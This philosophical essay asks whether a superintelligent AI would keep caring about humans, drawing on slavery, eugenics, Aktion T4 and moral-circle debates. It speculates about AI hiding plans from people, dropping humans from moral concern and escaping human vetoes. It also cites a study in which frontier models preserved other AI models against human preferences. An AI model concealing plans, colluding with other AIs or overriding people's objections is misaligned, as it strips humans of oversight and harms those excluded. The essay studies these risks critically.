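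Anderson's main case is slavery. People with unchecked power find it very hard to distinguish what is right from what they want, and she thinks they bend the facts or the principles without noticing. For example, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet opposed slavery and believed in universal human rights, but he wanted emancipation to take decades. He imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he wanted women's rights granted immediately. Anderson sees bias in his accepting a delay for slaves that he wouldn't accept for white women.

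Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that American abolitionists changed few slaveholders' minds by appealing to the Golden Rule or asking them to imagine themselves as slaves, because both sides accepted the principles and disagreed about how they applied. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and still say that someone who couldn't look after himself would want a kind master. He would be imagining himself as the kind of person he already believed slaves to be, so the exercise would not challenge that belief.

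Slaves' actions were harder to explain away. Slaveholders wrote that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. Cartwright had attributed the escapes to disease, but his diagnosis doesn't explain why free workers never wanted to trade places with slaves. Slaves also broke tools and walked off plantations without a pass. In parts of the French Caribbean and the American South, authorities responded to such unrest by granting slaves some rights, including Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain about abuse.

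Black abolitionists also corrected white abolitionists, who tended to describe slavery as cruelty and deprivation, which called for pity and protection. Black abolitionists answered that they were owed freedom, dignity and full legal rights. A sympathetic AI could easily make the same mistake as the white abolitionists, keeping humans safe, fed and entertained without understanding why they still complained.

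In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) concludes that the powerful rarely listen while they can enforce what they want, and that the oppressed must help make them listen. After emancipation, white observers took falling production and shorter working days as proof that freed people were lazy. In fact, freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. Anderson argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

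### Does the history show that much?

Critics say Anderson draws something like a law of history from one episode in one country. They add that if injustice could be corrected only when its victims rise up, nothing could improve for animals, small children or future generations. But laws do protect animals, children and the environment, and most of those laws came from people thinking about what they owed to others.

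*The Quest for Free Labor* covers three post-slavery societies, which partly addresses the objection that there are too few cases, but the three may not be independent. A historian interviewed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says that slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but that lasting moral advocacy against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. If he is right, the abolitions in several countries are closer to one data point than to many. His claim also suggests that the victims' resistance was not enough to end slavery, since they had already resisted for a very long time.

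The example of animals should worry humans as much as it reassures them, because laws against animal cruelty still allow people to eat animals in enormous numbers.

The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, agrees that power biases reasoning but doesn't think this explains the British abolition of the slave trade. The campaign ran from 1787 to 1807, and most of the people who founded it, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white and British. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, both former slaves, wrote influential books and helped to form an abolitionist group called the Sons of Africa, but Black abolitionists remained a minority. So slaves were mostly represented by British campaigners and did not argue with slave traders as equals.

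Tam also denies that the British public needed to discover that slavery was wrong. Even the trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided moral arguments and talked about the economy. Anderson likes to cite John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of her lectures, says he came to look back in horror on his past once the movement had begun to challenge the trade. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the campaign started and only spoken up in 1788, when that had become easier.

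Tam argues that the obstacle was a social norm. Members of a group expect each other to conform, and they feel bound by that expectation even when they privately think the norm is wrong. In imperial China, many parents bound their daughters' feet even though they knew it was cruel. British campaigners succeeded by appealing to national honour, which gave people a reason to act as Britons. Tam calls this "We"-reasoning.

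If Tam is right, an AI could understand that it was wronging people and continue because it was one of many systems that all expected each other to continue. But her account also gives some grounds for hope. The British public petitioned on behalf of slaves it had little reason to fear, partly out of concern for what sort of nation Britain was. An AI might similarly restrain itself because it thought of itself as an agent that treats people decently, though this is a guess, since nobody has observed such an AI. It would have to care about being that kind of agent, and nobody outside its group could make it care.

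### Carrie Buck's lawyer

Binding's committee gave patients no right of appeal and nobody to argue their side. Virginia's 1924 sterilisation law provided for both, but neither helped Carrie Buck, the first person the state chose to sterilise under it.

Buck was seventeen and pregnant when a court declared her feeble-minded. She said her foster parents' nephew had raped her. Her foster parents took the pregnancy as a sign of promiscuity, which they considered a sign of feeble-mindedness. After the birth she entered the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, where her mother was already an inmate. Albert Priddy, its superintendent, wanted to sterilise patients on a large scale.

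Priddy had already faced one real objection, in 1917, when George Mallory sued the Colony for sterilising his wife, Willie. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, a jury accepted Priddy's claim that the operation was medically necessary, and Virginia's highest court upheld the verdict but freed the members of the family whom the Colony still held. The case frightened Priddy into following the letter of the law. Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and legislator, then drafted bills to protect him, one of which retroactively legalised the commitment of everyone in the state's mental institutions. Strode also wrote the 1924 law, and he included its safeguards so that it would survive a challenge in court. Mallory's suit improved the procedure, but mainly in ways that made the next objection easier to defeat.

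The Colony's board had approved sixteen patients for sterilisation. To test the law, Priddy postponed every case except Buck's. The Colony had appointed a guardian for her, and at Priddy's request the guardian appealed. Strode represented the Colony, and Irving Whitehead represented Buck.

*Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) uses private letters and the Colony's records to show how close the two sides were. Whitehead and Strode had grown up on neighbouring farms and stayed friends all their lives. Whitehead had also sat on the Colony's first board, which chose Priddy as superintendent. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead, Strode and Priddy colluded to ensure the courts upheld the law.

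At the trial, Strode first called a nurse, three teachers and other local people, only two of whom had ever met Buck. Whitehead did not challenge weak testimony, conceded disputed facts, and called no witnesses, not even Buck, his client. After losing, he told the hospitals' board that the case was in "the best shape it could be" to go to the Supreme Court, according to DNALC's *Irving Whitehead, still image with audio*. His brief to that court argued that sterilisation violated Buck's bodily integrity and singled out people in institutions, but it accepted the claim that most needed challenging, that she was feeble-minded.

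In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that sterilisation was a lesser sacrifice, "often not felt to be such by those concerned", although Buck's lawyer had never asked her to tell a court what she felt. Holmes dismissed the complaint about unequal treatment as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments" and concluded that three generations of imbeciles were enough. Lombardo points out that this was wrong even by the Colony's own evidence. Priddy had testified that Buck had a mental age of nine, above the range that testers called "imbecile". Her daughter Vivian, the third generation, made her school's honour roll in 1931.

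An honest defence might have failed too, given how popular eugenics was, but it could have cited courts in other states that had seriously questioned the science behind similar laws. Instead, the ruling gave other states a law to copy. American authorities sterilised 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927 and almost 28,000 in the following decade.

A conclusion that has survived criticism normally deserves more trust, but only if the critic was trying to defeat it. Buck would arguably have been better off with no lawyer, because anyone reading the record could then have seen that nobody had defended her.

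### The halt of August 1941

From late 1939, a secret office in Berlin organised the killing of patients in psychiatric hospitals and homes for disabled people, a programme historians call Aktion T4. Its doctors chose victims mostly from questionnaires, without examining them. Staff gassed the patients at six sites and sent their families false causes of death. People outside the institutions did object on the patients' behalf, and the state appeared to give way.

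The programme didn't stay secret, and relatives and clergy began to complain. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon, which people copied and shared across Germany. Three weeks later Hitler ordered the gassing of patients to stop. By then the programme had killed about 70,000 people.

But the separate programme for killing disabled children had never stopped, and doctors and nurses in ordinary hospitals went on killing adults with drug overdoses and deliberate starvation until the end of the war. Estimates of total deaths start at around 200,000, so more patients probably died after the halt than before it.

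Historians disagree about why Hitler ordered the halt. Some credit the protests, because the regime had just invaded the Soviet Union and was anxious about morale at home. Others note that the planners had aimed to kill about 70,000 patients and had reached that number. The regime also had other uses for the staff, many of whom went on to run death camps for Jews in occupied Poland. These explanations are compatible. The organisers may have been willing to stop because they had reached their target, and may have stopped that month because of the protests.

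Even on the interpretation that gives protest the most credit, the Nazi regime still aimed to kill patients and changed only its method. Objections made mass gassing politically risky, so the killing moved to places where fewer people would see it. This may have spared some patients who would have died in the autumn of 1941, but the officials in charge had not accepted that they were wrong.

Galen's sermon was effective partly because it gave listeners a reason to fear for themselves. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could also kill the old, the infirm and soldiers who came home crippled. Any German could expect to grow old, and many had sons at the front. An AI has no comparable reason to fear such a policy, because it will not become an old or disabled human.

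### What humans might lack

People facing a much more powerful AI could lack the power to make their objections matter. Slaves could disrupt plantations because owners needed their work, and Hitler's government needed public support for a war. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and power stations might need nothing that people could withhold.

The people affected could lack the information they need to object. Germans learned about the gassings because the concealment was clumsy. An AI might hide its plans much better, or publish them in a form that would take a human lifetime to read. People who relied on the AI for most of their facts, as Buchanan thinks the public relied on eugenic experts, might not know there was anything to object to.

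Or the people affected could lack *standing*, meaning that the AI wouldn't treat their objections as a reason to reconsider. This would happen if it judged that they were wrong too often for it to defer to them. Buck's trial shows that people can lack standing even in a procedure that formally grants it.

These gaps need different remedies. Publishing an AI's plans informs people but doesn't give them the power to stop it, and without that information they won't know when to use an off switch. All of this is conjecture about future systems. Developers can retrain current models or take them out of service, so people's objections can still have an effect.

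### Why reciprocity gives no protection

A common reason for treating others well is that they can return the favour. To see when this reason stops applying, suppose that in each round an AI can give up something worth $c$ to help humans, and humans can give the AI help worth $g$. After each round, another follows with probability $p$. If the AI ever takes their help and gives nothing back, humans stop helping for good.

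An AI that always cooperates gains $g-c$ in each round, and the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-p)$. One that cheats immediately gains $g$ once. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$\frac{g-c}{1-p} \ge g, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p \ge \frac{c}{g}$$

If human help is worth ten times what the AI gives up by helping, a 10% chance of another round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If human help is worth only 1.1 times as much, the chance has to be at least 91%. When the value of human help, $g$, falls below what the AI gives up, $c$, the AI does better by not cooperating, even if the relationship is certain to continue. Threats don't change this result, because $g$ can include the harm that people refrain from doing, and a superintelligence might have little to fear from people.

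An AI that learned in training to cooperate with partners who could repay it might have learned either kindness or the inequality above. It would behave the same way in both cases until humans had nothing to offer. Developers could include characters in training who can never repay anything, though nobody knows how far the lesson would carry over.

### Could the AI raise our objections itself?

A defender of the AI might say that it doesn't need to hear from people because it could model their objections better than they could state them. It would never get tired or tongue-tied, and it could speak for people who can't speak at all.

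The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to assess this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle reasonably, a person must show that it burdens her more seriously than the alternatives would burden anyone else. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so many people's trivial complaints can't be added together to outweigh her serious one. Scanlon's underlying idea is that an agent should be able to justify its actions to each person they affect.

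His test seems at first to favour the AI. It depends on what people *could* reasonably reject, and people sometimes object unreasonably or fail to object when they should. A burglar's objection doesn't make burglary laws wrong, and Buck's silence in court didn't justify her sterilisation. An AI that perfectly understood everyone's reasons could therefore apply the test in private and get the right answer.

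It is hard to know how well an AI understands the people its reasoning affects. In the interview for Examining Ethics, Anderson calls moral intuitions about imagined cases *simulated deliberation*. People often regret real decisions even when they deliberated carefully with all the information in front of them, and she thinks deliberation about a case nobody takes seriously is even less reliable. When Condorcet sincerely imagined what slaves would do with their freedom, he pictured mobs.

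An AI would have a far better imagination, but a simulated objector has a weakness that better imagination may not cure. Suppose an AI makes 100 serious mistakes about people, and 80 of them happen because its model of people leaves something out. A simulation built on that model leaves out the same thing, so it can catch at most the other 20. Real people might be confused and miss half of each kind, but they would still catch 50. (The numbers are invented. If the AI's mistakes came mostly from faulty arithmetic, the simulation could easily do better than the people.)

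The first reply therefore works only if the AI checks its simulated objections against what people actually say and treats a mismatch as evidence against the simulation. Milli and colleagues' robot checked its model against human orders in a similar way.

Even if an AI simulates a person's objection perfectly, it can end the simulation whenever it likes and decide for itself whether it has answered well enough, whereas a real person can say that the answer missed the point. Anderson wants the powerless to make claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms". Scanlon's test doesn't require an actual conversation with the person affected, but an agent that really wanted to justify itself to her would have good reason to want one, because she is the best available check on whether it has succeeded. The main exceptions are people who can't take part, such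 as babies and patients with advanced dementia. Somebody has to imagine their objections, and an AI might do that better than Hoche did.

### Is reading the testimony enough?

The AI would also have read what excluded people wrote. Memoirs by former slaves helped change minds in Britain, and Tam credits Cugoano's and Equiano's books with refuting claims that Africans were naturally slavish. But readers still had to act on what they learned from those books, by petitioning Parliament and giving up sugar.

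Yaure (2020), in *To Reforge the Nation*, gives a reason to doubt that understanding someone's perspective leads to treating them as an equal. He studies the Black American abolitionists Frederick Douglass and Martin Delany. In his account, empathy directs attention to another person's interests and abilities, but a reader can understand these and still see that person as someone to look after. Regarding someone as an equal requires *acknowledgement*, which consists in how people treat each other from day to day. It also requires humility. Douglass and Harriet Jacobs, who had both escaped slavery, deliberately confronted white readers with how little they could understand of a slave's position.

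An AI that has read every surviving memoir might conclude that it understands excluded people completely, even though most slaves and most of Hoche's patients left no writing. The surviving record also contains no testimony from anyone excluded by a superintelligence, except fictional characters.

Yaure also thinks that arguing about whether a group belongs can backfire. Someone who sets out to prove that Black people deserve citizenship has accepted that their standing is an open question, and those in power can then manipulate the inquiry. Delany thought of citizenship as something a country grants to people once it decides they qualify, and he doubted that white Americans would ever grant it. Douglass held that Black Americans were already citizens because they lived out one of the country's basic principles by resisting tyranny, and that other Americans had only to respond to that fact.

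Humans would be in Delany's position if an AI treated their standing as something it still had to decide. For the second reply to work, the AI would have to read testimony as Douglass meant it, as coming from people whose claims already bound the reader, even when their complaints resembled nothing in its training data. But Yaure's view makes it harder for a society to discover that it has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, because nobody may reopen the question of who counts. Those outside the boundary would have to make others notice them through their actions. Animals can do little of this, and humans facing a superintelligence might not be able to either.

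### Could other AIs object for us?

If humans are too weak to object, perhaps other AIs could do it for them. An AI advocate could understand plans that no human could, and several together might have enough power to make their objections count. British abolition is an encouraging precedent, since people with political influence used it on behalf of people who had none.

Advocates would first have to be independent of the system they were criticising. Buck's lawyer, Whitehead, was competent, but that didn't help her because he wanted the other side to win. AIs that shared a developer with the system under review, or that stood to share the resources it was taking from people, would be tied to that system at least as closely as Whitehead was to the other side.

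They would also need to make different mistakes. Suppose three AI advocates each miss 10% of serious wrongs. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same wrong with probability

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or once in a thousand. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three acquired from similar training data, they will all miss at least 8% of serious wrongs, and adding a hundred more advocates with the same blind spot won't help. The dialect tests suggest that models from different companies do share some biases, though those were biases about groups of humans.

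An honest and perceptive advocate may still ask for less than the people it represents would ask for themselves. The British campaign aimed to end the slave trade, while Cugoano wanted to end slavery itself, which made him an outlier in the movement. AI advocates might similarly win humans a comfortable reserve when humans wanted a say in what happened outside it. Scanlon allows that a trustee might object on behalf of a creature that can't object for itself. But most humans can object, so their trustee would have to keep asking what they wanted and accept correction.

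People would therefore need some way to choose and dismiss their advocates. Buck had no such control, since the Colony had appointed the guardian who brought her appeal. If humans could reliably replace an AI advocate that failed them, they would still have a little of the power that the reply assumes they have lost. They would do best to set up such an arrangement while they still have much more power than that.

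## Whether better reasoning would widen or narrow concern

An optimist could argue that a superintelligence wouldn't reason its way out of caring about people, because that takes bad arguments and a superintelligence would be better than anyone at spotting them. Eugenics was bad science. Galton had no good evidence that poverty was inborn, the disease Cartwright described didn't exist, and Buchanan blames false beliefs like these for much of the harm the movement did. Careful reasoning exposed these beliefs as false. Over a longer period, it also seems to have enlarged the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests an agent or a society takes into account, so a much better reasoner might care about even more beings than people do. This argument is conjecture, as are its critics' claims about what a superintelligence would conclude.

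### Singer's argument from consistency

In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) trace the modern image of the circle to the historian William Lecky, who in 1869 described how people's benevolence had spread from the family to the class and the nation, and then towards all humanity and animals. Peter Singer offered an explanation for this trend in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), arguing that altruism began with people helping their relatives and that reasoning carried it further. Someone who has to justify his conduct to his whole group must give a reason that would count for anybody, so he can't treat his own interests as more important just because they are his. Once he accepts that, he will struggle to explain why it should apply only within the group.

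*Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) reprints a passage in which Singer writes that limiting equal consideration to our own species is as arbitrary as limiting it to our own race. He thinks the circle of moral concern should keep growing until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer describes how he gets people to notice that they already accept a wide principle. He asks whether they would save a child drowning in a shallow pond, and then whether it would matter if the child were in another country but just as easy to save. Virtually everyone says that distance and nationality make no moral difference. He then points out that they could save a child abroad for about the price of a CD. (Most of them presumably went on buying CDs, so people can follow an argument of this kind without acting on it.)

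There is some historical evidence that one way of thinking can lead to several reforms. Anthis and Paez point out that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery and supported women's equality, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and moral consideration for animals, long before most people did. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found the society that became the RSPCA. These men are not a random sample, though, since people tend to remember reformers whose causes won.

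### Do cleverer agents behave better?

The economist Scott Sumner defended a more general optimism in the podcast debate *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Doom Debates, 2025), where he explained why he thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. According to the blogger Peter McCluskey, who has replied to him twice, Sumner sees a pattern of agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously hopeful that it will continue in AIs smarter than humans. Sumner also thinks an AI that didn't share its makers' values might have better ethics than one that did. For example, an AI built by Nazis would have empathised more with Jews if it had failed to absorb Nazi values. Our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and a wiser AI might correct them.

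Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, presents the argument for this view before rejecting it: someone who is better at reasoning and learning in general should also be better at moral reasoning and learning. Dung's example comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The example is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who fled, including Einstein, were Jewish and didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime. German doctors, who were also highly educated, joined the Nazi party at a much higher rate than the general population.

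Aaronson also argued that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent can't believe that education improves people morally. A reader of *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post that quotes him, replied that knowledge helps agents achieve the goals they already have. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim suffer may stop, because the child already minds causing suffering, but a psychopath won't. This seems right, and it explains how education can improve most people without implying that it would improve an AI. McCluskey adds that psychopaths can apparently empathise when it serves their goals but usually don't, so they don't lack understanding.

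### Consistency works in both directions

Singer's argument gives an agent a reason to treat similar beings alike, but consistency alone doesn't settle how well to treat them. As in the argument from marginal cases, an agent that finds no relevant difference between two groups can either give the neglected group more concern or give the favoured group less. People have usually given the neglected group more, because they belonged to the favoured group themselves and hardly anyone can sincerely believe that his own pain doesn't matter. An AI doesn't belong to humanity, so if humanity is the favoured group, nothing comparable stops the AI from giving it less concern.

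The AI could instead start from its own interests, as Singer's reasoner does. It would then have to include humans unless it found a relevant difference between them and itself. Its greater intelligence is an obvious candidate, but Singer would reject it. According to a summary of his view from Oxford University Press, our basic concern for the interests of others shouldn't depend on what they are like, as long as they can suffer. But consistency alone doesn't require this principle. An AI could consistently give every being a weight proportional to its intelligence, provided it accepted a lower weight for itself than for any more intelligent being.

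Consistency could even be a reason to give up special concern for humans. An AI trained to put humans first might come to see this priority as a prejudice in favour of one species, a view Singer's argument would support. It would then treat humans as one group of sentient beings among many, and if it followed the argument from efficiency, it could leave them with nothing.

### Would the wider circle include humans?

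McCluskey divides Sumner's optimism into two claims. McCluskey gives a probability above 90% to the first, that the world will belong to agents who cooperate, partly because they follow an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. He finds the evidence less reassuring for the second, that those agents will cooperate with humans. AIs could keep their promises to each other, share resources fairly and never fight, yet still treat people roughly as people treat chickens.

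Chickens are a useful comparison because ignorance doesn't explain how people treat them. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do. Yet around 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and vegetarians have remained at 5% or 6% of the population since 1999. McCluskey thinks people respond mainly to cost. In his view, growing wealth has slightly improved how humans treat animals, but growing intelligence hasn't. A superintelligence might be rich enough to treat us well at very little cost, but it would still need a motive to do so. Even if it did treat us well, we might not enjoy the treatment. McCluskey points out that adults now protect children too closely for them to wander as they once did, and he can easily imagine AIs treating us like that.

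A moral circle can also grow while losing some of the beings inside it. Anthis and Paez say that a community's circle has expanded when it gives more consideration to a number of beings that previously had less than full consideration. They call this gross expansion, since it ignores losses, and they discuss what a net measure would look like. If a society drops a group of 1,000 individuals and admits two groups of 100, it has gained one group and lost 800 individuals. Now suppose an AI begins by caring about eight billion humans, then admits a trillion digital minds and drops the humans. In billions, its circle has grown by

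$$1{,}000 - 8 = 992$$

which would be a far larger expansion than any in human history. The forecast that reasoning widens the circle could come true without helping anyone alive today.

*The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* questions whether a circle is the right image for moral concern. No obvious measure of distance ranks every kind of being from the centre to the edge, and greater concern for one group may not increase concern for another. An AI's concern might extend first to the beings most similar to itself, which could leave humans far from the centre.

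### Gods, ancestors and prisoners

The historical trend also depends on whom one counts. The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, lists beings for whom concern has shrunk. Ancient states consulted their gods on policy and tried to respect the gods' wishes and property. Families made offerings to their ancestors and held land partly to protect the graves. Modern courts, by contrast, readily set aside a dead person's instructions, and people have ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Snakes once held sacred are now treated as ordinary animals. Prisoners have arguably done badly too. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and Gwern doubts that modern imprisonment is much better than the measured physical punishments it replaced.

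One objection is that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them. Gwern cites C. S. Lewis, who argued that people did not become more humane when they stopped executing witches, since they had merely stopped believing that witches existed. But if losing the gods was only a change of factual belief, so was some of the growth in concern for animals, which owed something to evidence that they can suffer. Gwern complains that believers in moral progress count each widening of concern as progress and define away each narrowing, so their thesis "assumes its conclusion".

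Declining concern for gods is weak evidence of moral narrowing if gods never existed. The treatment of prisoners is stronger evidence, because nobody doubts that prisoners exist. Their treatment suggests that concern has moved unevenly, though the abolition of slavery still counts as widening. Judging the past by present values also makes the trend look smoother than it was, because any society that does so will tend to find that history has been moving towards its own values. An AI that had stopped caring about humans could also look back from its new values and see progress. If it had decided that humans weren't persons, it might think it had only corrected a factual mistake.

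### When the difference is real

Lewis's distinction matters even more for the comparison between eugenics and AI. An argument for excluding a group as less capable needs a factual claim, that the group is less capable, and a principle, that less capable beings deserve less moral concern. Galton's factual claim was mostly false, so better science could defeat his argument even for people who accepted the principle. But a superintelligence really would be more capable than humans, and better science would only make it more certain of that.

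If accepting the fact and accepting the principle are independent, the chance that a reasoner accepts the whole argument is

$$P(\text{argument}) = P(\text{fact}) \times P(\text{principle})$$

Suppose someone has an 80% chance of believing Galton's factual claim and a 50% chance of accepting the principle, which makes 40% overall. Learning some genetics cuts the 80% to almost nothing, and the 40% falls with it. When a superintelligence compares itself with us, the first number is 100%, so the overall chance is the full 50%. The numbers are invented, but whatever the right ones are, only rejecting the principle can lower the result. In the notation for a claim, $c = w(r)\,b$, the AI has measured the rank $r$ correctly, and everything depends on how it sets $w$. (A threshold view with the line below humans would be enough.)

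The contrast is only partial. Hoche's conclusion, unlike Galton's, depended on a principle that no discovery could refute, so his reasoning is a better guide to what an AI might argue. An AI could also be right about the gap in intelligence but wrong to infer a gap in the ability to suffer. In that case, better facts would still help.

People do reject the idea that being less clever makes someone count for less, at least among themselves. Hospitals treat broken legs regardless of how clever the patient is. In an 1809 letter about the abilities of Black people, Thomas Jefferson wrote that talent was no measure of rights, and that Newton's superior understanding hadn't made him lord over other people or their property. An AI that agreed would have no reason to discount us for being less clever. But Jefferson owned slaves until he died, so an AI's ability to state his view well would be only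 limited reassurance.

### Can reasoning supply the principle?

Whether reasoning alone would lead an AI to agree with Jefferson depends partly on what morality is. A moral realist thinks there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes about them. If Jefferson is right that greater ability gives nobody a stronger claim, and this is such a fact, a superintelligence would be well placed to discover it by reasoning. But Kagan, who thinks moral status rises with capacity, could be right, and then better reasoning would lead the AI to rank humans below itself.

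An AI might also discover the moral truth and not care. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro developed, holds that an agent's intelligence is independent of its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Dung defends the thesis by arguing that even a superintelligence that understood morality and could reconsider its goals would usually have no reason to change them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already has.

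Some realists reply that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, a view called internalism, so an AI that truly judged exclusion to be wrong would have some motivation to avoid it. Dung rejects this objection to the thesis. Even if internalism is true, the motivation needn't be strong. A smoker can sincerely judge that he ought to stop, feel some motivation to do so, and still light another cigarette.

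An anti-realist denies that there are moral facts of this kind. On this view, reasoning can correct an AI's factual beliefs, find contradictions in its values and work out what those values imply, but it can't establish which values the AI should start with. McCluskey suspects that Sumner's example works only if Nazi morality contained contradictions for the AI to find. Sumner may be close to anti-realism, since McCluskey reads him as following the philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom morality can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history. If so, Sumner's optimism should depend less on how well an AI reasons than on which society's values it starts from.

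On an anti-realist view, an AI that started with a firm belief in human equality could reason its way to Jefferson's position, because any other position would contradict that belief. An AI that started with a firm belief that pigs matter less because they are less intelligent could reason its way to the opposite position. Human writing contains both beliefs, and many people hold both.

### Handing decisions to AIs that revise their values

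Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for superintelligence. The essay proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments, a plan meant to work whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, these AIs would try to find them and act on them. If there aren't, they would look for a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection, like a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its supporters.

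Much of the case for handing over rests on humans' poor moral record. Nearly all past societies practised some form of oppression that horrifies people now, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. Good advice from AIs might not be enough, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it. AIs could be cleverer and faster than people, and also more virtuous, because their makers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not select for in people. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would have less than a tenth of that. On those guesses, failing to hand over would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value.

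For Bentham's Bulldog, long reflection isn't enough to make an AI trustworthy. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, won't lock in their current values, and have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. An AI that met all these conditions would be much safer than one that was only very clever. Under the proposal, humans could also keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

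It is hard to see how anyone would check whether an AI was good enough at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers. But Singer, Kagan and Buchanan disagree about whether moral status rises with capacity, so a panel of philosophers like them couldn't agree on whether an AI was right to rank humans below itself. The public may be too trusting. In nine studies totaling 3,895 participants, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that people inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

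Bentham's Bulldog also opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting an amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and Carlsen's moves can't harm the amateur. Bentham's Bulldog predicts that people will especially dislike the AIs' most radical advice, because people have already made the moral changes they found easy. That may be true, but people who believed it would learn to distrust their own outrage, and Anderson's history suggests that resistance from those affected is one of the few things that corrects the powerful. Bentham's Bulldog does want humans to be able to take back control through a legal process after an early handover.

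Another worry is that reflection would make an AI's values more coherent than people want theirs to be, and so lead it to conclusions they hate. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if rationality requires coherence, people should welcome the result, and if it doesn't, an AI that is good at philosophy will see nothing special about coherence and won't follow it to those conclusions. The second part of this argument works only if an AI would need a reason to care about coherence. If coherence is a matter of taste, training might give an AI a stronger taste for it than people have. An AI that disliked unexplained exceptions might soon want to revise the principle of human equality, which has awkward borderline cases.

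The plan also requires AIs that care about whatever turns out to be right. An AI could instead care about people directly, as parents care about their children without consulting a theory. The first kind could correct human mistakes about animals or digital minds, but a sufficiently persuasive argument, sound or not, could turn it against us. The second kind would be harder to argue out of its concern, but also harder to correct. Bentham's Bulldog prefers the first and holds that our wishes should give way when they conflict with what is objectively valuable.

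### Van Belle's list of principles

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes eight principles that might govern how a sentient superintelligence treats humans, and gives a confidence level for each.

| Principle | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Treat lesser beings as you hope your own successors will treat you | High |
| The more sentient a being is, the more moral it is | Low |
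| The more sentient a being is, the finer its moral distinctions | High |
| Superintelligences vary more in their morality than humans do | High |
| Preserve other species in case they have qualities nobody can replace | High |
| Protect beings that might be sentient | High |
| Favour offspring, parents and family | Low |
| Give less sentient species fewer rights and resources | High |

Van Belle has little confidence that more advanced minds will be more moral, partly because power corrupts and partly because an AI could become powerful without becoming more conscious. He is highly confident in the principle that would place humans below such an AI, but equally confident in several that would favour us, such as protecting beings that might be sentient.

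Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list. He calls the confidence levels subjective and tentative, and offers them mostly to start a discussion. They don't show which principle would take priority if two conflicted. An AI might protect humans because they could be sentient and still give them very little.

Van Belle also calls the last principle in the table speciesism, and expects it to lead an AI to put its own needs above those of humans. But ranking beings by sentience differs from speciesism, because it would require an AI that felt less than humans do to put them above itself, whereas a speciesist AI would put itself first regardless. Under the first principle, an AI's hope for good treatment from its successors gives it a reason to be kind only if it can't control them and its example would influence them.

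Van Belle has low confidence in family loyalty, which implies that humans couldn't count on special treatment for having created the AI. AIs may still be loyal to each other. He cites a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which current frontier models seemed to put preserving other AI models above human preferences. That result concerns present models in experiments, but McCluskey's distinction gives a reason to look for this kind of behaviour, since the models were cooperating with each other at the expense of what humans wanted.
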